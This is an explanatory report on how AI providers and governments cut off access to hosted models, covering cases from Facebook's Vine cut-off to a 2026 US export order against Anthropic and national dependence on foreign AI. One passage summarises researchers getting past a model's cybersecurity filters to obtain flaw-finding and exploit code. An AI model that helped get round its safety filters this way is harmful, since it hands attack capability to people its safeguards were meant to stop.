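Facebook used to let outside apps see a user's list of friends, which helped people find friends on a new service. On 24 January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos. The same day, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The emails became public almost six years later, when a British parliamentary committee published documents from a lawsuit by Six4Three, a small developer.

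In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would generally lose access to most data about users' friends. Existing apps had a year to adapt. Six4Three's app, which searched friends' photos for pictures of people in swimwear, couldn't work without that data. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, which was a serious concern. Under the old rules, a quiz app had collected data on up to 87 million people, and that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the published documents showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep fuller access.

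The US Federal Trade Commission challenged Facebook's treatment of rival apps in a 2020 antitrust case. Judge James Boasberg rejected that part of the complaint in 2021, holding that a company may generally refuse to deal with its competitors and that the individual cut-offs had happened too long ago. Nobody outside Facebook had seen the emails, so Vine's makers could hardly have used them in time.

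Twitter cut off outside developers in 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought it. On 12 January, apps for reading and writing tweets, such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific, stopped working, with no warning to their developers. Five days later Twitter said it was enforcing "long-standing" rules, and two days after that it changed its developer agreement to ban substitutes for its own apps. In March it introduced paid access at $100 a month for small users, and *Wired* reported that large customers would pay at least $42,000 a month. Tweetbot's makers released an app for Mastodon, a much smaller network, and asked subscribers to forgo refunds that the makers could hardly afford.

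Reddit kept access open but charged a price that most outside apps couldn't pay. It announced the change in April 2023, told developers the price at the end of May and began charging on 1 July. Christian Selig, who made a popular app called Apollo, was quoted $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so its bill would have been:

7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

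Thousands of Reddit's forums closed for two days in protest. Reddit exempted some apps for disabled users but kept the new price for others, and Apollo shut down on 30 June. A few apps survived by charging subscriptions. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company could no longer subsidise commercial apps and AI companies should pay for the conversations they used for training. These are ordinary commercial aims, but the new price had the same effect on Selig as closing his account.

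### Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, which made an AI coding editor. Anthropic gave less than five days' notice, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf at the time, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. He didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking any rules.

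Windsurf offered its customers Google's Gemini instead, let them enter their own Anthropic API keys, and looked for Claude capacity from other hosts. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf regained full access to Claude only about six weeks after the cut-off. Anthropic's shortage of chips can't have eased much in that time, so Anthropic probably cut Windsurf off mainly because OpenAI planned to buy it.

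Anthropic next cut off OpenAI itself, as *Wired* reported on 1 August 2025. State of AI attributes the decision to benchmarking (tests that compare models), but Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. Anthropic also said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI said evaluating other companies' models was standard practice and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. OpenAI had plenty of alternatives, including its own models, and released GPT-5 the following week.

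In January 2026 Anthropic also stopped engineers at Musk's AI company, xAI, from using Claude, which they had been accessing through Cursor, another coding editor. State of AI reports that an xAI co-founder told staff the team would lose some productivity and speed up work on its own coding models. Losing access can therefore give a rival one more reason to build a replacement.

### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor, and its return

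Cursor let developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed.

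Cursor never lost the OpenAI models it already had. OpenAI extended access when the November deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The first reports can mislead readers about the dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, placed the announcement on Saturday 29 August, a day after the date on OpenAI's notice, and State of AI's headline made it sound as if the cut-off had already happened.

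One part of the August decision did take effect immediately: OpenAI refused to supply Cursor with any future models, including Astra, its next flagship. This lasted 96 days, until the December agreement. Because Cursor is marketed on offering the best models, falling behind rivals for three months could matter more than losing an old model.

OpenAI said it distrusted the new owner because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms on distillation. OpenAI also argued that it had to be more careful about who used Astra because of its greater capabilities. It praised Cursor's own team and didn't accuse them of anything.

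Trust was probably not OpenAI's only consideration, since it also sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that keeping the strongest models out of Cursor would help Codex stand out, and that OpenAI was giving up revenue for control over how developers reached its models. The public record doesn't show how much either motive mattered.

Cursor could do little except negotiate, since it had agreed to the cancellation clause. Its customers could do even less. State of AI points out that their choice of models depended on a contract they had never seen and a sale they had no say in. Constantin writes that European rules on switching between cloud services didn't help them either, because the rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those the provider cuts off.

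However, developers could have entered their own API keys and paid OpenAI directly (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). This would have preserved access to the models OpenAI allowed, but IDC notes that developers who use a personal key lose Cursor's own system for choosing models, handling bills and routing requests. It would also have given OpenAI, rather than Cursor, the direct relationship with each developer.

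The December agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams but didn't describe it, and neither company disclosed the financial terms. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week, and the editor now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra.

### Cursor's own model

Cursor was in a better position than most companies that build on hosted models, because it had its own model, Composer. It made Composer by taking Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and training it further for coding. Cursor says that more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was its own. Even so, starting from Kimi spared it the expense of training a large language model from scratch.

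Moonshot can stop improving Kimi or publish its next model on stricter terms, but it cannot switch off the weights Cursor already has. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all cut Cursor off at once, Cursor could have kept its editor running on Composer as long as it had machines to run the model. Many of its customers might still have left, because they chose Cursor partly for access to other companies' models.

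The company had been reducing its dependence for some time. In November 2025 it claimed that its in-house models generated more code than almost any other language models in the world (Bort, 2025, *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup*). It made this claim before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, so the claim is evidence of an early strategy but not of how good the Kimi-based model was.

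After OpenAI's announcement, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. If so, ending access to the existing models in November would have interrupted only that share, even if no one had switched to other models first. But Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and traffic is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a developer might use Composer for routine work and OpenAI's models for the hardest tasks.

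The threat was weak for other reasons besides Composer. In July, Cursor had also released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division, and it was available on every plan. Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, said Anthropic would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Losing Anthropic would have been much harder for Cursor, because Claude was the most heavily used family of models there.

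Composer probably made it easier for Cursor to wait for a better agreement. There is no evidence that it changed OpenAI's mind, and OpenAI's explanation was about safeguards. The case is stronger evidence that open weights can limit the damage from a cut-off than that they can prevent one.

The fallback also shifted some of Cursor's dependence to SpaceX, which supplied computing power for training Composer even before it bought Cursor. A small developer could download Kimi too, but would have to use it more or less as it is, without Cursor's further training or SpaceX's chips.

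### Switching models and leaving a social network

In one respect, the older cases overstate the risk of building on AI, because a developer can switch from GPT to Claude without anyone else having to switch. Tweetbot's makers could build a very similar app for Mastodon, but they couldn't bring along the people their users wanted to read. Apollo was useless without Reddit, while Windsurf and Cursor could offer other models immediately.

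But AI products tie developers to a provider in their own ways. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns developers about prompts, project rules, stored memory and agent workflows that work with only one provider. (An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools.) Suppose a firm has an agent that fixes bugs overnight. Its engineers have spent months learning how much to spell out in the instructions, which tools the model misuses and when it should stop and ask for approval. A new model may follow the same instructions differently, so the engineers have to retest everything before letting it change the company's code. If the old provider stored the agent's notes on past work, the firm must also export them.

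These ties will probably grow as agents take on longer jobs. But a good replacement model can help with the move by rewriting the instructions and running the tests, while nothing comparable could have helped Selig rebuild Reddit's audience.

AI companies most resemble the suppliers in the older cases in that they compete with their customers. Facebook had reason to want people to share videos on Facebook instead of Vine, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools alongside the models that other coding tools need. By cutting off a successful customer, such a supplier weakens a rival and may win the rival's users.

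Large customers have some power in return. Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults* describes model developers courting popular apps, which can steer their users towards one model or another. SpaceX also had leverage over Anthropic, which had been buying computing power from it since May. State of AI suggests that Anthropic stayed because of this and the revenue from Cursor, although Anthropic gave no reason. An independent developer with a few thousand users has neither kind of leverage and is more likely to be cut off, as the makers of Tweetbot were.

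### The case for letting providers cut customers off

A provider that could never end a contract would have to keep serving people who break the law or copy its work, and could do little beyond suing after the damage was done. Amazon had a duty to stop selling unlicensed books, and AWS had evidence of violent posts that Parler had left up. OpenAI had a sworn admission of distillation to support its worries about SpaceX.

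Scarce capacity is a better excuse for AI providers than it was for the older platforms. Every reply from a model uses expensive chips, and a provider that gives them to one customer can't give them to another. But the provider still decides which customers get less. Anthropic quickly restored Windsurf's access, which suggests that a provider can face a real shortage and still choose whom to cut off for other reasons.

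Windsurf and Cursor faced cut-offs largely because of who was buying them. The provider acted on a prediction about the new owner, as Anthropic does when it excludes firms with Chinese owners. Such a prediction may be reasonable, but the customer can't disprove it by behaving well.

A good reason for acting also doesn't justify every way of doing it. Amazon could have stopped selling the Orwell books without deleting readers' copies, and it later promised not to delete such copies. OpenAI eventually accepted contractual and technical protections instead of a cut-off, though it might not have obtained them without the ability to threaten one. Longer notice would have helped in nearly all the cases, but it is hardest to justify when a customer is causing harm in the meantime.

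### Eight cases compared

These cases show that platform companies can cut off those who build on them and that several have done so, sometimes to direct competitors, but they can't show how often this happens. Reporters and courts are more likely to notice when a famous company is cut off than when a small one quietly loses its account. A developer who drops a feature after a private warning may never tell anyone, and Facebook's emails about Vine stayed hidden for years. Many uneventful dealings also go unreported, such as the nearly four years in which OpenAI supplied Cursor before the dispute.

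| Who lost access | Ground given | Notice | Recourse | Alternative | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle readers, 2009 | Seller had no US rights | None | Lawsuit | A licensed edition | Settlement limited future deletions |
| Vine and other apps on Facebook, 2013–15 | Privacy, for the general change; emails about Vine showed no such reason | None for Vine; a year for existing apps in 2014 | Lawsuits; antitrust claim over rival apps failed | Other ways to find friends, often worse | Some chosen firms kept fuller access |
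| Parler, from AWS, 2021 | Violent posts | About a day | Judge refused to restore service | A smaller host | Offline for five weeks |
| Twitter apps, 2023 | Breach of "long-standing" rules | None | None effective | Mastodon, without Twitter's audience | Tweetbot and Twitterrific closed |
| Reddit apps, 2023 | Cost of supporting commercial apps | About a month after developers learned the price | Protest; some exemptions | Pay, or close | Apollo closed; a few apps charged subscriptions |
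| Windsurf, from Anthropic, 2025 | Possible sale to OpenAI; scarce capacity | Less than five days | Negotiation | Gemini, other hosts, customers' own keys | Access returned under a different buyer |
| OpenAI, from Anthropic, 2025 | Use of coding tools in breach of terms | No public notice | Public complaint | Its own models | GPT-5 came out the following week |
| Cursor, from OpenAI, 2026 (new models only) | Distrust of SpaceX | 76 days for existing models; none for new ones | Negotiation | Claude, Grok, Composer, customers' own keys | Existing models stayed; new ones arrived after 96 days |

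## How governments can act on users through a few providers

A government can cut people off from a hosted model by ordering the provider to do it, without finding the users or touching their machines. The cut-offs that Windsurf and Cursor faced were company decisions, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to impose one. Anthropic complied but protested that the order was a mistake.

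### From the letter to the models' return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic disabled both models for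 all customers that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised for the disruption and said its other models would keep working.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organizations and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Fable remained blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

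The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then no order restricted Mythos either, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company as still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have it. The government therefore still had influence over who could use Mythos after its legal order had ended.

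### Why a rule on nationality shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Blocking access from foreign countries would not have been enough, because the order covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. Business users were even harder to check, because a firm's software sends requests under the firm's API key and the provider can't normally tell which employee made them.

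The company also had a strong incentive to block too many people, because serving one foreigner by mistake could have broken the law and the order set no penalty for shutting out Americans.

Being based in the United States did little to help Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers. Its platform depends on Anthropic's models, and its development team includes Canadians working from Canada. The company sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stanciuc, 2026).

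A provider could prepare for another such order by collecting proof of citizenship from all its users, so that only foreigners would lose access. That would do less damage overall, but it would probably also make these orders easier to issue, since fewer American customers would complain.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can do this through published rules or by sending a company an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter's requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just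 Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

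The order could reach people inside the United States because of a rule on *deemed exports*. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, for example by showing secret chip designs to a visiting engineer, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Whether answering a visiting engineer's question about a spreadsheet is also an export depends on what the provider has released. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities.

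| What might be the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous replies, such as code for an attack | Foreigners who receive those replies | Most replies are harmless, and the letter restricted whole models |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as no export |

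The last of these has the least support in existing law, but the government needed it to justify a ban on all foreign use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) takes the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, but legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt.

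Commerce could reply that a hosted model gives away more than ordinary software does, because a rival can distil it by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review sees little reason to count distillation as a release. Commerce's rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, was more generous to the government. He found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, and thought a blanket ban might be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The legal question therefore depends partly on whether the filters worked well enough, which the two sides also disputed.

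Legion also raised free speech in its lawsuit. US law on emergency economic powers protects "informational materials" from government restrictions, and Legion argues that the order violated this protection. Lutnick had relied on a different statute, but the export rules contain a similar exception for widely published software. Fable doesn't fit that exception neatly, because Anthropic had let the public use the model but kept the software secret. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should still include free-speech protections.

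Legion also invoked the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on this doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Federal courts generally don't rule on an order that is no longer in force unless it is likely to recur, so a short shutdown can end before any judge decides whether it was legal.

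### The dispute over the danger

Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's filters and have the model identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

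Anthropic gives a different account of the danger. It tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the code for the one exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But some of the officials involved also came to see the document that had alarmed them as misleading, according to a New York Times report cited by Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*.

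In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. The company might have done this after a phone call, without an order, but the officials say they had already tried calling.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards that a government might use in such a case. It could restrict only models that let an adversary do something other available tools don't. Anthropic's defence assumes this standard, and if Anthropic's tests are correct, Fable should have stayed online under it. Or the government could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The argument for this stricter standard is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting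 too late. It is also easier to administer, since officials needn't know what every other model can do. But nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

The government hasn't published which standard it applied. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had carried out more than 40 model evaluations by July, but Hoefer objects that no public rule connects CAISI's findings to consequences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

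Secrecy makes it hard to rule out worse motives. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also competes with it. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to drop limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rasser doesn't claim the order was retaliation. He argues that even if the evidence was sound, a company's fate shouldn't depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He proposes an agency that would check such a report within 72 hours and choose among several remedies. For a narrow bypass like this one, the remedy might have been a patch and closer monitoring while the model stayed online.

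Nearly 80 security professionals wrote to the government to object that it had taken the best tools away from people who protect computer systems, while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Christakis adds that nationality is a poor measure of danger. The order covered a French specialist guarding a hospital's network but not an American criminal.

Anthropic had itself warned that a model of this kind was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

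### Whether the order was a "kill switch" against Europe

Politicians in several countries took the shutdown as proof that Washington could cut off their access to AI. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, agrees that the dependence is real but argues that the United States did not aim this order at Europe. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when the company did so. A state trying to deprive foreigners of a technology would presumably have kept it available to its own citizens.

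Christakis attributes the focus on foreigners to the lack of a better legal tool. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, so it is a poor basis for ordering them to stop. No US agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine. Export controls were available that afternoon, and they are designed to restrict access by foreigners. In the 1990s, the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

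This account of the motive is convincing, as far as the public evidence goes. It offers limited reassurance about the future, because it also implies that the US government has a fast way to cut off foreigners but no equally clear way to cut off Americans. A later administration that did want to pressure an ally could use the same letter with a shorter list of nationalities.

The episode shows that one government can remove a leading model from use worldwide within hours by writing to one company, and that the company may comply while publicly disputing the reasons. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen. Because this one ended in an agreement, it also doesn't show what the government would do if a provider refused outright, or whether a court would let a ban continue for months. It is also unclear whether other companies would be treated the same way, since in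 mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

### Government review before release

Kessler has hinted at further use. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was talking about companies that don't follow an officially voluntary process.

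President Trump had created that process on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, through the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing of new models.

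Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 partners instead, and the government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

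A delay like this attracts far less attention than a shutdown. Nobody's software stopped working, so no customer could show a judge a broken product, as Legion could. Most users never learned what they could have done with the model in those 12 days, while the approved partners got a head start on their competitors.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have cooperated willingly. It had been showing the model to the government for a month, and had its own reasons to want good relations and a second opinion on safety. The think tank, which opposes the administration, also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it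 to the other. It has no evidence that anyone has done this, but argues that the public could not find out if they did.

The administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, may see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for the framework's release. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

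Keeping some of this secret may be justified, because a published list of tests for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold of computing power or capability above which the government reviews a model.

### European and Chinese powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have two protections against such fines, neither of which Anthropic had on 12 June: the Commission must first send the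 provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

The Act also applies by territory. A provider can obey an EU restriction by closing its service in the member states, which is technically much easier than sorting users by nationality. People elsewhere would keep their access. The Commission could cut off several hundred million Europeans, but it could not do to Americans what Lutnick's letter did to Europeans.

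China regulates public AI services more closely. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" in what their models produce. If they find someone using the service illegally, they must warn the user or restrict the account, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can arrange technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

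These measures direct how providers use all four levers, whereas the US order concerned only access. China's government can therefore influence what a chatbot tells people as well as whether they can use it. The measures do not cover a company or university that runs a model without offering a service to the public. A Chinese firm that hosts an open-weight model for its own engineers is therefore exempt from them, though other Chinese laws still apply.

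### How few companies a government has to instruct

One letter cut off every Fable user, a cut-off share of 100%. That included customers who used the model through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For Claude as a whole, the share was close to zero, because everyone could fall back on an older model. How much that switch matters depends on the work. A lawyer summarising a contract might hardly notice it, but someone trying to find a software flaw before attackers do would.

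A government could go further and order several companies to stop all service. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as US developers with a clear lead. Suppose three American companies serve 45, 25 and 10 of every 100 users with closed models, while hosts in several countries serve the other 20 with open-weight models. Suppose also that 60% of users can switch within a week, and that each company has enough spare machines to serve 50% more users. The 80 to 20 split roughly matches the division of usage that Brookings cited, and the other numbers are invented.

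| Companies ordered to stop | Cut off at once | Able to switch | Spare places elsewhere | Still cut off after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 45 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| All three | 80 | 48 | 10 | 70 |

The two extra letters raise the immediate loss from 45 users to 80, but they almost quadruple the loss after a week, because closing all three companies leaves 48 people competing for ten places. When only one company closes, its rivals can absorb everyone who is ready to move.

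This example assumes that the government does not act against the open-weight hosts. It could also order American hosts to stop, but it would have to contact more companies, and it has no direct authority over hosts abroad or copies on people's own servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The US review framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

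The cut-off share also doesn't capture the subtler power to choose who gets access. Officials decided who could use a model while everyone else waited, both with the list attached to the second Mythos letter and with the 20 or so partners for GPT-5.6. The number of people without access doesn't show whether the government chose the users it approved for their skill in defending power grids or for their loyalty.

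## Assessments of national dependence on foreign models

Britain had no say in the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos, and it had no comparable model of its own. The British government asked for an exemption and the US government refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. *Sovereign AI* is a country's ability to run and govern AI without another state's continued consent. No country has this ability for every part of the technology, so most governments have to decide which parts to control themselves.

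### What a country depends on

If a hospital in Leeds uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes, it depends on the model's provider. The provider in turn depends on chips, data centres and engineers, most of them abroad.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What a middle-sized state can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other US designers; TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML | A stock of imported chips |
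| Data centres | Mostly American cloud companies | Sites big enough for essential public services |
| Model weights | US and Chinese developers | Copies of open-weight models, and smaller models of its own |
| Running the model | Developers and cloud companies | A service for government and critical infrastructure |
| Data | Public bodies, companies and the public | National records, and texts in national languages |
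| Skills | Universities and AI companies | Enough people to test, adapt and run models, if they stay |
| Law | Each state, within its territory | Rules for services at home, but no power to make a foreign developer supply them |

Some of these losses would hurt much sooner than others. If the provider closed the hospital's account, the summaries would stop that day, but if the United States banned chip sales to Britain, the chips already there could run for years.

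A country doesn't necessarily control the machines on its soil. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a *control plane*, the software that manages the machines and decides who may use them. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in British data centres could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. The school's announcement doesn't define sovereign control, and a looser definition would give a higher figure. The government's plans may not change the share under sovereign control much. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* reports that the government is looking for a broker to combine existing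 clouds, most of them American, into a national computing resource.

The weights of the most capable models are the hardest thing for a middle-sized state to produce. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, draws about 5. But the cost of matching older models falls quickly. By their estimate, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined state can therefore build its own models if it accepts that they will lag behind the most capable ones.

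The kind of security a country wants also matters. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) assesses 12 countries and blocs on autonomy, meaning control over AI, and resilience, meaning the ability to keep it running through a shock. If the hospital signed contracts with providers in two countries, it would gain resilience but hardly any autonomy. Running AI on one server of its own would give it autonomy, but it would lose the AI if that server broke.

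### Counting national programmes

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tracks government projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project needs material government support, an explicit national purpose, and real investment in computing, models or data. Among projects with public budgets, infrastructure needs only $2 million of government money to qualify, and a model or dataset needs only $250,000.

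The index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by June 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). In February, before the order to Anthropic, CNAS (2026) observed that many governments were already hedging against the loss of American technology. Investment is much more concentrated than the projects. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

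Most of these projects still rely on foreign companies. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Fourteen of the 25 model projects that name their base model used Meta's Llama. Relying on Llama is less of a problem than relying on foreign partners or chips, because Meta can't switch off weights a country already has.

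The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the latest data. The increase could reflect more independence or less disclosure.

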